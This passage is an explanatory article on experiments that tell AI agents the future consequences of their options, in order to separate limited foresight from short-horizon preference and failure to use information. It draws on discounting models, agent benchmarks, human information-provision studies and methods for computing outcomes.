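# Telling AI Agents the Future Consequences of Their Options to Test for Limited Foresight

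## Why a short-sighted choice has several possible causes

Researchers can investigate why an AI agent makes short-sighted choices by telling it the future consequences of its options. An agent here is a program that picks a series of actions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. Many current agents run on large language models, which read a text description of the situation and write out the next action. A choice is short-sighted when the agent gives up a larger later gain for a smaller immediate one.

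Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Tasteful Agent* that hasty code and clean code can pass the same tests on the day an agent writes them, but each later change takes less work if the code is clean. An agent might write the hasty version for several reasons. It may have limited foresight, meaning that it did not work out that later changes would get harder, but would have given this some weight if it had. It may have a short-horizon preference, meaning that it foresaw the extra work and gave it little or no weight. Or the cause may be failure to use, meaning that the agent had the information and an aim that called for using it, such as an instruction to keep the code easy to maintain, but made a choice that reflected neither.

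The code is the same in all three cases, but the fixes differ. A better planning procedure helps an agent that does not look far enough ahead, but it does little for one that gives no weight to later problems.

### How different agents make the same choices

Two numbers describe how an agent treats delay. The planning horizon, written h, is how many steps ahead the agent takes outcomes into account when it chooses. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an outcome's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.8, a payoff one step away counts for 80% of its face value and a payoff two steps away for 64%. If rₜ is the payoff that arrives t steps from now, the agent gives each option the score

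r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γʰrₕ

(the sum of γᵗ × rₜ for t from 0 to h) and takes the option with the highest score.

The agent has two options. Option A gives a reward of 10 now. Option B gives 4 now and another 12 after D steps. A always scores 10, so B scores higher only if its later reward adds more than 6 to its score.

One agent has h = 3 and γ = 1, so it counts everything up to three steps ahead at full value and ignores anything later. Another has unlimited lookahead and γ = 0.8. Their scores for option B differ considerably, but at every delay the scores are either both above 10 or both below it.

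| Delay D | B's score, h = 3 and γ = 1 | B's score, unlimited h and γ = 0.8 | Both agents choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 13.6 | B |
| 2 | 16 | 11.7 | B |
| 3 | 16 | 10.1 | B |
| 4 | 4 | 8.9 | A |
| 5 | 4 | 7.9 | A |

At three steps, the discounting agent values the late 12 at 12 × 0.512 = 6.1, which is just enough for the agent to choose it. At four steps, the value falls to 12 × 0.410 = 4.9, which is too little. An experimenter who varied only the delay could never tell these two agents apart.

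Varying B's late payoff distinguishes the discounting agent from the agent with h = 3. If the payoff rises from 12 to 30 at D = 4, the discounting agent scores B at 16.3 and switches to it, as it would for any payoff above about 14.7. The agent with h = 3 stays with A however large the late payoff is.

An agent that ignores the million may still have foreseen it. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines "constant horizon" discounting, under which an agent gives full weight to payoffs within a fixed number of steps and zero weight to all later ones. Such an agent may know that the million is coming but give it no weight because it arrives after the cut-off. If the cut-off is three steps ahead, the agent has the same score formula as one that can compute only three steps ahead, so the two make identical choices whatever the payoffs and delays.

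The literature often fails to distinguish an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead from one that cares only about rewards within those steps. Lattimore and Hutter give game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth as an example of constant-horizon discounting, though a chess program stops at a certain depth because its search is limited. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulate short-sighted people to test methods that infer goals from behaviour. One of their simulated people performs only h steps of the planning calculation, and they describe this person as one who "cares equally about rewards for a horizon h". Describing a limit on computation as a preference is harmless for their purpose, because the behaviour is the same, but it obscures the difference for anyone trying to learn the cause of the behaviour.

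The opposite inference also fails. An agent that responds to bigger late payoffs, as the γ = 0.8 agent does, does not necessarily prefer early ones. Lattimore and Hutter mention that γ can also be read as describing an agent that expects to die with probability 1 − γ at each step. Under this reading, the discount at γ = 0.8 reflects a belief about the world, namely that the agent has a one-in-five chance of dying at each step.

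*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) works out another alternative, in which the agent is perfectly patient but forecasts badly. When it simulates a future payoff, it gets the true value plus a random error whose variance grows with the delay. Knowing that its forecasts are noisy, the agent shades each one toward the average value of such payoffs, and shades distant ones most. If that average is zero and the error variance grows linearly with the delay, the agent's average estimate of a payoff t steps away is the true value multiplied by 1/(1 + αt), where α is the error variance added per step divided by the variance of payoffs in general. This is the hyperbolic curve that economists often fit to human impatience.

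If α = 0.3 in the example, the patient, noisy forecaster values option B on average at 10.3 when D = 3 and at 9.5 when D = 4, so it too switches from B to A at four steps. If the late payoff is raised to 30, its estimate rises to 17.6 and it switches back to B. It passes every test that the discounting agent passes, even though it has no preference for the present. Gabaix and Laibson add that this kind of discounting would disappear if the agent were fully informed, whereas a true time preference would remain.

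An experiment by Blanchard and Hayden supports the same point with real choices made by monkeys. In an abstract computer task, the monkeys behaved as if a reward lost 10% of its value with every second of delay. In a foraging task with matching delays, the same monkeys hardly discounted delayed rewards. Most of their apparent impatience seems to have come from not understanding the abstract task.

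In all these cases, the agent's choice depends on how well it works out a late payoff multiplied by how much weight it gives to a payoff it has worked out. The choice alone therefore can't separate the two. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function (what it wants) and a planner (how it turns wants into actions), and show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Observing the agent in more environments does not remove the ambiguity, and neither does preferring the simplest explanation. Removing it requires an assumption from outside the observations. A natural one here is that telling an agent a fact changes what it knows but not what it wants. This is plausible but sometimes false, and much of the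 difficulty in running the experiment is making it true.

### What a short lookahead can cost

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, give a worst-case answer for agents with truncated lookahead. For each option, such an agent adds up the payoffs along the best course it can find over the next k steps and counts everything later as zero. (Their k includes the present step, so h = 3 corresponds to k = 4.)

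They then construct a task to defeat it, consisting of a string of forks. At each fork, the two branches look the same for k steps, with no payoff on either. At step k + 1, the good branch pays R, the largest single payoff in the task, and the decoy branch pays nothing. Both branches then lead to the next fork. The agent rates the two branches equally every time, and the construction makes it break ties in favour of the decoy. The payoff comes within view only after the agent has chosen its branch.

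Over a task of H steps, the agent falls short of the best possible total by R × (H − 1)/(k + 1), with the fraction rounded down. In a 21-step task, an agent with k = 4 misses four payoffs of size R, and an agent with k = 9 misses two. Looking further ahead reduces the possible loss, but it still grows with the length of the task for any fixed lookahead.

This environment is contrived, and an agent could lose far less in a task that gave any early hint of the better branch. Whether the shortfall is a mistake also depends on its cause. An agent may count everything after step k as zero because it cannot compute step k + 1, or because it gives that step no weight. Both agents lose the same amount of undiscounted payoff, but the second loses nothing by its own weights, and information about later payoffs gives it no reason to choose differently.

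### Evidence from language models

There is evidence that each of the three causes can operate in language models. Some of the evidence for limited foresight comes from Wang and colleagues' own experiments. Their agents answered questions by moving step by step through a knowledge graph, a network of facts joined by relations. The researchers set traps, which were moves that scored best at the next step but led to poor regions of the graph. They kept the model and the scoring fixed and changed only the rule for picking moves. Agents took the trap at the first move 55.6% of the time under a rule that looked one step ahead, and 23.6% of the time under a rule that simulated a few steps further. When the researchers forced a correct first move, the rules performed equally well, so the early choice caused most of the damage. But the lookahead was a procedure built around the model. Nobody told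 the model the future consequences of its moves, so the result doesn't show how the model itself would have weighed them.

A preference for sooner rewards is easiest to measure when the outcomes are stated, because the model then has nothing to foresee. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard questionnaire of choices between money sooner and more money later, with the amounts and delays given. The models' discount rates were below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. A lower rate means more patience, so this result counts against assuming that a short-sighted model must be impatient. But asking for step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters favour the present more strongly and made one with 8 billion unusually patient, so an experimenter can't assume that the questionnaire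 result holds in a different task.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) describes models that fail to use what they foresee, writing out deep searches but choosing their moves based only on the shallow part.

The study by Pan and colleagues provides the largest body of evidence on delayed consequences in realistic agent work, and it shows how hard it is to infer a cause from a pattern of errors. They collected transcripts of agents working on software and machine-learning tasks and looked for decision forks. A fork is either a point where two attempts at the same task went different ways and one did better, or a point where an agent took a direction, hit a failure and recovered by another route. The recorded outcome identifies the better direction. A model under test reads the task, the transcript up to the fork and a neutral description of both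 directions, then picks one.

The benchmark has 502 such questions. The model answers each one twice, with the options in opposite orders, and gets credit only if both answers are right, so guessing scores 25%. The best of the 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 59.7%.

Pan and colleagues then sorted the forks by how far into the future an observer would have to see to tell which direction was better.

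| Where the deciding evidence appears | Questions | Mean accuracy, 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact is already in the transcript | 158 | 62.3% |
| Hints in the transcript suffice together | 219 | 42.9% |
| The first observation after the fork | 56 | 31.5% |
| A completed check or longer later work | 69 | 21.0% |

A short planning horizon would produce a steep fall like this one, but so could a preference for short-term results. Pan and colleagues conclude that answering the questions requires predicting the later work. However, the prompt's only criterion is "the better technical decision", with no time span for judging it, so a model that valued quick progress could predict the future correctly and still give the losing answer.

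The sorting also has problems. Late-evidence forks are by definition those where the transcript contains less of the information needed to choose correctly, so even a planner with no horizon limit should do worse on them. GPT-5.5, which was also one of the models tested, assigned the levels after seeing the right answers, and hindsight can make a hint seem clearer than it was. The mix of questions also differs between rows of the table. Forks between parallel software attempts were the easiest kind, with a mean accuracy of 58.1%, and they make up 72 of the 158 questions in the top row but only 3 of the 69 in the bottom row.

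Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest changed GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by −0.2 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by +2.2. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the evidence is not available when the models choose. But the results would look the same if the models foresaw the outcome and gave it little weight, since thinking longer need not change that weight.

Pan and colleagues also gave an agent written notes on 41 software tasks, telling it which direction to take and which to avoid at each decision point. Its success rate rose from 14.6% to 39.0%. This comes close to the experiment that is needed, but an agent that cared only about the next step could have improved as much by following the instructions. To test whether the agent had been failing because it didn't know the future consequences of its options, the notes would have to describe those consequences and leave the choice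 to the agent.

The experiment therefore gives the agent the same decisions in two arms. In the baseline arm, the agent sees each decision as it stands. In the supplied arm, it also sees supplied consequences before it chooses, which are the delayed outcomes of each option that the experimenter has computed in advance. If the agent took option A only because it had not worked out that option B yields 12 later, its choices should move toward B in the supplied arm. If it gives that 12 too little weight, or fails to act on what it knows, it should keep choosing A.

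## What a change in choices shows, and what no change shows

Suppose option B's late payoff of 12 arrives after five steps. In the baseline arm, the agent with h = 3 scores B at 4 and the agent with γ = 0.8 scores it at 7.9, so both choose option A, which pays 10.

The experimenter then tells both agents that B has a payoff of 12 after five steps. The h = 3 agent does not discount payoffs, so its score for B rises to 16 and it switches to B. The γ = 0.8 agent had already counted this payoff, so its score for B stays at 7.9 and it still chooses A.

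The same message affects two other agents from the previous section differently. Gabaix and Laibson's patient but noisy forecaster (with α = 0.3) estimates the 12 as 4.8 on average, but a message it trusts corrects the estimate to 12. Lattimore and Hutter's constant-horizon agent already knows about the 12 but gives it no weight, so the message has no effect.

| Agent | B's score, baseline arm | B's score, supplied arm | Choice in the supplied arm |
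|---|---|---|---|
| Computes only three steps ahead, γ = 1 | 4 | 16 | B |
| Patient, with noisy forecasts | 8.8 | 16 | B |
| Unlimited lookahead, γ = 0.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 | A |
| Knows of payoffs after step 3 but gives them no weight | 4 | 4 | A |

The test misclassifies one agent, which discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step only because it might die before they arrive. This agent accepts that B yields a reward of 12 at step five, but it estimates its chance of surviving to receive it at 0.33, so it still chooses A. The agent is patient, and it chooses A because of a belief that the message did not address. The message therefore has to cover whether the agent will receive the reward as well as how large the reward is.

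### What the inference assumes

Economists use the same design on people and call it an information provision experiment. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, start from the standard view that choices depend on preferences, constraints and beliefs. Information changes the beliefs, including beliefs about the constraints. Balla-Elliott (2023), in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, describes a chain in which the assigned arm determines the information, the information changes a belief, and the belief changes behaviour. If behaviour stays the same, the information may not have changed the belief, or the change in belief may not have affected behaviour.

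Random assignment makes the arms comparable, and with a software agent the experimenter can also give the identical decision to fresh copies in both arms. But this does not guarantee exclusion, the assumption that the arm affects actions only through beliefs. *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (Vilfort and Zhang, 2023) gives emotion as an example of a threat to this assumption. A message that alarms people can violate exclusion if the alarm directly changes what they do, but not if it only changes what they believe.

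Vilfort and Zhang also require that only one relevant feature of the beliefs differs between the two arms. An AI agent that reads "B pays 12 later" may also infer that the experimenter wants it to pick B. If it does, two beliefs have changed, and the experimenter cannot tell from its choice which one mattered.

Interpreting an AI agent's choices in this test requires three assumptions: the agent understood the consequences it was told, it believed them, and they affected its choice only through its beliefs about outcomes. Each assumption, if false, can lead to a different wrong conclusion.

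A short-sighted planner that misunderstands the stated consequences can look impatient. An h = 3 agent that mistakenly attaches the 12 to option A will stay with A, and the experimenter may conclude that it does not care about later payoffs. The experimenter can catch this mistake with a comprehension check, by asking the agent to state and compare the consequences.

Even partial disbelief leads to the same error. Suppose a patient agent gives the message a probability p of being true, and otherwise expects nothing after the first 4. It scores B at 4 + 12p, so it switches only if p is above one half. At p = 0.4 it scores B at 8.8 and stays with A, although it cares fully about the future. An experimenter can check for disbelief by asking the agent what it expects to happen.

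A message can cause the opposite error if its wording, rather than its information, changes the agent's choice. The γ = 0.8 agent may treat a vivid description of B's reward as a recommendation and switch to B, even though the description gives it no new information. The experimenter would then wrongly report that the agent had limited foresight. The usual safeguard is a placebo arm, in which the agent gets text of similar length and tone that doesn't indicate which option leads to a reward later.

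### How far each result should move the odds

An experimenter can rarely be certain that all three assumptions hold, so a result changes how likely each cause is but doesn't prove any of them. For example, an experimenter might start with probabilities of 0.5 for limited foresight, 0.3 for short-horizon preference and 0.2 for failure to use.

The chance that the agent shifts to B depends on the cause. An agent with limited foresight shifts with probability 0.8 rather than 1, because it may misread or doubt the message. An agent with a short-horizon preference shifts with probability 0.1, because the wording may push it toward B. An agent that fails to use what it knows shifts with probability 0.2, because seeing the payoff just before choosing may prompt it to act on what it knows.

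Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the chance of the observed result, then divides each product by their sum. If the choices shift, the products are 0.40, 0.03 and 0.04, which sum to 0.47, so the probability of limited foresight becomes 0.40/0.47 = 0.85. If the choices don't shift, the products are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.16, which sum to 0.53.

| Cause | Prior | Chance of a shift | After a shift | After no shift |
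|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Short-horizon preference | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Failure to use | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

If telling an agent the future consequences of its options changes its choices, limited foresight is clearly the most likely explanation. No change is evidence against limited foresight, but the leading explanation is then barely more likely than not, and the experimenter still doesn't know whether to work on the agent's values or on its use of information.

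Repeating the experiment does little to distinguish preference from failure to use the message. A null result has a probability of 0.9 under preference and 0.8 under failure to use the message, so each null result multiplies the odds of preference over failure to use by only 1.125. Starting from odds of 1.5 to 1, it would take 16 independent null results to make preference nine times as likely. The results would probably not be independent, since an agent that misreads a message once is likely to misread the same format again.

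The strength of the evidence also depends on the assumptions. If the message reads like a recommendation, the chance of a shift might rise to 0.6 for both of the other causes. A shift then raises the probability of limited foresight only from 0.50 to 0.57. If the message is so confusing that an agent with limited foresight shifts only 40% of the time, a null result leaves limited foresight at 0.41 and the other two causes at 0.37 and 0.22. Limited foresight is still the most likely explanation, and the experimenter has learned very little.

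### Mixed causes and partial shifts

These calculations treat the causes as alternatives, but one agent can have several. For example, an agent might compute only three steps ahead and also discount at γ = 0.85. Once it knows about the reward of 12, it values that reward at 12 × 0.444 = 5.3. This brings B's total to 9.3, which is still below A's. Because the agent's choice doesn't change, the experimenter may conclude that its foresight was fine.

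Varying the late payoff in both arms reveals both the agent's short lookahead and its discounting. In the baseline arm, this agent never finds the late payoff, so no increase in it changes the agent's choice. In the supplied arm, the agent switches to B once the late payoff passes about 13.5, whereas a fully patient agent would switch at 6. If the agent understood and believed what it read, the short lookahead explains the difference between the arms, and the discounting explains the difference between 13.5 and 6.

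A partial shift is harder to interpret. Suppose a language model picks B in 20% of decisions in the baseline arm and 50% in the supplied arm. It may have lacked foresight in three decisions out of ten and had some other reason for choosing A in the five where it still does. Or it may treat every message as only partly credible, so that each decision becomes somewhat more likely to go to B. Running each decision many times helps to distinguish these explanations. Under the first, some decisions switch to B and others don't change, whereas the second should produce a smaller change across many decisions.

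Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Haaland and colleagues point out that when some participants overestimate a quantity and others underestimate it, learning the true figure moves them in opposite directions and the average effect shrinks. An agent might expect a late payoff of 20 from B when the truth is 5. It should move from B to A when it learns this, but if testers only count how often it picks B, the correction will look like a step toward short-sightedness. If testers ask for the agent's forecasts beforehand, they can predict the direction of each shift. They can also check whether the wording caused the shift, since a shift caused by the information should be larger where the forecast was further off.

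A small average shift may also understate how much an agent cares about the future. Balla-Elliott argues that people whose decisions depend heavily on a belief have reason to inform themselves beforehand. A homeowner deciding whether to refinance has probably already looked up house prices, so being told another figure barely changes their belief. Standard estimates give such people little weight, and in five of the six published studies that Balla-Elliott reanalysed, the average effect of beliefs on behaviour was larger than the standard estimate. An agent could likewise plan carefully only where late payoffs matter most to it. The shift would then come mostly from decisions where late payoffs matter little to it.

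### Tasks that set the agent's aim

Many tasks instruct the agent to get the highest total reward by the end. This makes foresight easier to test, but it prevents the experimenter from learning the agent's own time preference. Suppose a model would discount at γ = 0.8 without that instruction. If it follows the instruction, it adds 4 and 12 and picks B, as a fully patient model would. The two models' choices match in both arms as long as they plan equally well.

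A shift to B in such a task shows that the model could pursue the assigned total once it had the facts. If the instruction rules out preference and the other numbers from the example stay the same, the probability of limited foresight after a shift is 0.91. If the model understood and believed the message but still chooses A, the natural interpretation is that it failed to use the information, though a preference for early rewards strong enough to override the instruction would produce the same choice.

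To study the model's own preference, the experimenter has to leave the aim unstated, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues did with their questionnaire. But then it is hard to say that a model choosing A has failed to use what it knows.

### Payday borrowers and the added-up cost

Field experiments on people have run into most of these problems. A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday, with a fee of about $15 to $17 per $100 borrowed. Borrowers often renew the loan and pay the fee again. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2009) tested whether telling borrowers about these costs would reduce borrowing.

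Bertrand and Morse worked with a large American lender to replace the envelopes in which clerks hand over the cash. One version showed how the fees on a $300 loan build up, from $45 for two weeks to $270 for three months, next to the cost of the same debt on a credit card, which runs from $2.50 to $15. Other versions compared annual interest rates or showed how long borrowers typically take to repay. A control group got the ordinary envelope. The researchers randomised the version by store and day across 77 stores and followed 1,441 borrowers through the lender's records for about four months.

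The control group borrowed in 54.2% of the pay cycles that followed. The rate was 5.9 percentage points lower among borrowers who saw the added-up fees, a relative drop of 11%. Limited foresight would produce this pattern. It is also consistent with a small phone survey, in which most borrowers who estimated the cost of borrowing $300 for three months gave the fee for a single pay cycle.

But the envelope added up the fees, compared them with a much cheaper product and drew attention to months instead of weeks, all at once. Bertrand and Morse write that they "cannot isolate a precise mechanism". The other two envelopes had smaller estimated effects, of 3.5 and 3.7 points, but the differences between the three could be due to chance. The study had no placebo envelope with an equally striking design but no cost information. The closest thing was a savings planner that the researchers added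 to some envelopes. It had no detectable effect on borrowing, so extra material alone probably doesn't explain the fall.

Most of the borrowing continued, and Bertrand and Morse leave open why. The borrowers who did not change their behavior may already have been choosing well, given an urgent need for cash, or the information on the envelope may have been too weak to correct their mistakes. The phone survey reached only 185 people, too few to link what borrowers believed to how they responded.

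A later study, *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2020), measured foresight directly by asking 1,205 borrowers in Indiana how likely they were to take another payday loan within eight weeks. The average answer was 70%, and 74% of the control group took one. The least experienced quarter guessed 20 points too low, while the rest were right on average. Borrowers also valued a $100 reward for staying out of debt about 30% more than they would have if they had expected their later choices to match their present wishes. They apparently foresaw that they would borrow again, and more than they wanted to.

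Bertrand and Morse's subjects had taken out nine loans on average in the previous year, although Allcott and colleagues describe them as first-time borrowers and suggest that the envelopes worked by correcting inexperienced borrowers' poor foresight. The envelopes may instead have given borrowers a total they hadn't worked out, since someone can correctly expect to pay a $45 fee six times without adding it up to $270. Texas later required similar disclosures statewide, and Wang and Burke (2021), in *The Effects of Disclosure and Enforcement on Payday Lending in Texas*, found that loan volume fell by 13% in the first six months. There is therefore good evidence that the information reduces borrowing, but much less evidence about why.

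### Retirement-income projections

The placebo group in Goda, Manchester and Sojourner's *What Will My Account Really Be Worth?* (2013) changed what the researchers could conclude. They randomly assigned 16,881 University of Minnesota employees, by department, to four groups. One group got nothing. The placebo group got a brochure with general advice on retirement planning and the steps for enrolling in a voluntary savings plan. A third group's brochure added a projection of how much extra contributions would add to the account by retirement, and the fourth group's brochure also converted that sum into yearly retirement income.

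Over about six months, employees who got the full projections were 1.2 percentage points more likely to change their contributions than those who got nothing, and they increased their saving by $85 a year more. If the experiment had included only these two groups, the researchers would probably have attributed the difference to the projections. But the full-projection group did not differ significantly from the placebo group, and Goda and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the mailing alone produced the increase.

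They also varied the projections at random. Some graphs used example contributions of up to $250 per pay period and others up to $500. The larger examples raised contributions by $104 a year, more than the $85 effect of the whole mailing, although they gave no new information about what a dollar of saving would earn. Varying the assumed rate of return among 3%, 5% and 7% had no detectable effect, even though the rate does change what a saved dollar is worth at retirement.

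It is unclear even whether the projections raised or lowered people's estimates of the income their saving would produce. Many people underestimate compound growth, so a projection might persuade them that saving pays better than they thought. In *How Do Retirement Income Projections Affect Saving Behavior?*, Goda instead interprets the results as a sign that people overestimate the income their current saving will produce. Such people would save more after discovering a shortfall. The researchers surveyed beliefs only after the mailing, so they could not measure how each person's beliefs changed. The choice between A and B is simpler in this respect, because learning of an unforeseen late payoff from B can only make B more attractive.

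The follow-up survey gives some clues about the people who did not respond to the projections. The effect of the full projections was $208 a year smaller for each standard deviation of agreement that one should live for today, as one would expect from a short-horizon preference. It was also $233 smaller for each standard deviation in the tendency to put off thinking about retirement saving, which looks more like failure to use the information, and $181 smaller for each standard deviation of difficulty in paying monthly bills. People who had trouble paying bills may have understood the projection and cared about it, but had no money to spare. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because only about 22% of employees answered the survey and the mailing had affected them more than employees in general.

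The same three researchers and two colleagues later measured misjudgement and impatience separately in *Predicting Retirement Savings Using Survey Measures of Exponential-Growth Bias and Present Bias* (Goda, Levy and colleagues, 2018). They paid 2,315 Americans for accurate answers to questions about compound interest and asked them to choose between hypothetical sums at different dates. The two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.04, and about 40% of people both underestimated compound growth and gave extra weight to the present. A projection could correct these people's arithmetic without changing how much they save.

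## Computing the consequences of each option

The experimenter has to establish what each option leads to before telling an agent, for example, that option B gives a reward of 12 at step five. If the environment is small and its rules are available, they can calculate every outcome exactly. If the environment is software they can duplicate, they can try each option in a separate copy and record what happens. Otherwise they need a learned world model, which predicts how the environment changes after an action.

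All of these methods also need a continuation policy, an assumed rule for how the agent chooses its later actions, because most delayed outcomes depend on what the agent does in the meantime.

### Solving a small environment exactly

Suppose that B's 12 arrives only if the agent continues an investment at each of the next five steps, and that stopping at any step yields 1 and ends the investment. The calculation starts at step five, where continuing yields 12 and stopping yields 1, so continuing is best. At step four, continuing leads to that 12, so it again beats stopping. The same holds at each earlier step, so at the first choice B's total is 4 + 12 = 16, against 10 for A.

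In general, the best total obtainable from situation s at step t is

Vₜ(s) = the maximum over actions a of [r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₜ₊₁(s′)]

where r(s, a) is the immediate payoff, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over every possible next situation s′. The formula has no discount factor because the experimenter is working out what will happen, and the weight it deserves is up to the agent.

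This method is practical when the environment has few distinct situations, even if it has many possible sequences of actions. For example, an agent that chooses whether to invest at each of 20 steps has about a million possible sequences. But if only the number of investments so far matters, there are at most 21 situations to evaluate at any step. Grid worlds and simple simulated economies are often this small, but a large codebase or the open web is not.

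The calculation adds no error of its own, but its rules must match those of the environment in which the agent acts. The surest way to achieve this is to run the calculation and the environment from the same program, as Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) do in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*. A language model writes the program from a plain description of the rules, and the researchers accept it if it runs and never breaks conditions declared in advance. They call such a program "verified", but its rules can still be wrong. When a weak model wrote the code, every program passed the checks, but none got every branch of the rules right. An experimenter who uses generated code for an existing environment should therefore first compare its predictions with real transitions.

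### Choosing a continuation policy

The value of 12 for B is correct under optimal play. But the agent from earlier sections looks only three steps ahead and doesn't discount. If it takes B without being told anything, the 12 is still four steps away at step one. The agent sees only the 1 it can get by stopping, so it stops.

| Continuation policy | What follows B's initial 4 | B's total |
|---|---|---|
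| Optimal play | 12 at step five | 16 |
| Fixed rule: keep up the investment with probability 0.9 at each step | 12 with probability 0.59, otherwise 1 | 11.5 on average |
| The uninformed agent's own behaviour | 1 at step one | 5 |

Assuming optimal play shows what an option makes possible. That is the right benchmark for an agent that will follow through, but "B pays 12" is a false forecast for an agent that will abandon the investment. If such an agent correctly expects to abandon it, the agent has a good reason to choose A, but the experimenter may conclude that it doesn't care about later payoffs.

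Using the agent's own later behaviour avoids that false forecast. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a situation as the chance of success if the current agent carries on from there, so the same action becomes more valuable as the agent improves. But in a test of foresight, using the agent's own behaviour can hide the effect the experimenter is looking for. If the experimenter runs an uninformed copy of the agent and reports that B leads to a total of 5, even a perfectly patient agent will stay with A, because the reported total reflects the copy's limited foresight.

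The copy should therefore receive the message about consequences too. This is circular, because the outcome stated in the message depends on the message itself. To resolve this, the experimenter can start with the optimal-play figure, give it to copies of the agent and measure how often they finish the investment. If they nearly always do, the figure is accurate for informed agents. If they finish only 59% of the time, the experimenter has to revise the message and run the copies again.

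A fixed rule, such as a scripted player that takes over after the first choice, gives every agent the same consequences and makes results from different models comparable. Those consequences are accurate only if the agent would behave like the script or the script really does take over.

For most experiments, the best solution is to tell the agent that B yields 12 at step five if the agent keeps up the investment and 1 if it stops. This statement is true whatever the agent does later. The experimenter can also make B binding, so that the investment continues automatically and there are no later choices to predict. If B is not binding, the experimenter should record whether the agent follows through, because an agent that picks B and stops at step one ends up with 5.

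### Copying the environment

When an environment is too large to solve, the experimenter can copy it and do a rollout, which is one simulated run after a given option. The copy has to include everything that affects later events. Some coding agents reset their workspace with Git, a program that tracks versions of files. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that this restores the files but not the memory of running programs, so the two no longer match.

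State held by outside services is harder to copy. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that edits a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring the local sandbox removes the report but leaves the database edited. In a test of two options, running option A first would therefore change the starting point for option B. Guo and colleagues' system records an action that reverses each supported remote change, but this works only where the service allows the change to be undone. They also warn that after a restore, an agent's history may describe effects that no longer exist. An experimenter should therefore make sure that the agent facing the real decision is a fresh copy with no record of the trial runs.

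Copying can also be slow. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes chip-design and software tools that have to restart from a saved file whenever an agent goes back to try something else, which takes time and memory. An experimenter using such a tool can run fewer rollouts, and a few rollouts give a poor estimate of any outcome that involves chance.

If an option succeeds with probability p, the standard error of the success rate over n independent rollouts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.29 with 3 rollouts and 0.08 with 40.

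These errors can make a message favour the wrong option. Suppose now that B's 12 arrives with probability 0.6 whatever the agent does, and that otherwise nothing arrives. B then averages 4 + 0.6 × 12 = 11.2, which is more than A. With three rollouts, there is a 35% chance that the 12 arrives at most once, which puts the estimate for B at 8 or less and makes A look better. With 40 rollouts, the chance that A looks better falls to about 7%. When chance affects both options, running them with the same random events also helps, because neither option then benefits from a luckier run.

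### Predicting outcomes with a learned model

Real websites usually can't be copied or reset, so an agent can't test an action there, such as submitting an order, without actually taking it. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore used a language model to predict what each action would do. The agent completed 37% of tasks on a set of real websites with one-step predictions and 26% without them.

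Longer predictions are less reliable because each step builds on the last. If a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, it predicts all t steps correctly with probability about (1 − ε)ᵗ. At ε = 0.05, that is 77% for five steps and 36% for 20.

Schwoebel and colleagues compared step-by-step prediction with code in three small simulated worlds. In one of them, a software team's technical debt adds one new bug per step for every four units of debt. A language model with 7 billion parameters wrote code for each world's rules, and the code matched the true outcome throughout all 24 rollouts of 20 steps. When the same model predicted each next state directly, it completed none of the 24 correctly. On average, its first error came at about step 1.4 in the software world and step 11 in the world where it stayed accurate longest.

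The code was also much faster than the model, running about 15,000 steps per second compared with 0.32. Forty rollouts of 20 steps for each of two options would take a tenth of a second with the code and 83 minutes with the model.

But code isn't always this accurate. *PatchWorld* (2026) tests programs that predict the text an environment returns when part of its state is hidden. After five steps, the best program's predictions scored 0.58 on a measure of word overlap with the true text, where 1 is perfect.

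For environments described by numbers, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rough limit of εLᴴ/(L − 1) on the error after H steps. Here ε is the largest one-step error, and L, which is above 1, is the largest factor by which the gap between two states can grow in one step. With L = 1.2, the limit is about 12 times the one-step error after five steps and 192 times after 20. One safeguard is to train several models and distrust the rollouts on which they disagree.

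A model that predicts single steps accurately may still fail to predict a whole procedure. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *R-WoM* that three language models picked the true next screen from two candidates 77% to 86% of the time. But when the models wrote full plans for computer tasks, only 50% to 65% of the plans matched the procedures in the relevant tutorials. Giving the models the tutorials raised this to between 85% and 95%. An experimenter can likewise supply the world model with documentation for the environment.

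Drift can also make options look more alike than they are. When Gu and colleagues extended their predictions to two and three steps, the benefit shrank. The model had to make up the agent's later actions as well as their results, and it tended to choose helpful-looking actions that weren't available on the predicted page, so every option seemed to lead somewhere reasonable. If an experimenter supplied consequences with this fault, even a far-sighted agent would have little reason to switch options, and the experimenter could mistake its failure to switch for indifference to the future.

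### What accurate consequences were worth in ALFWorld

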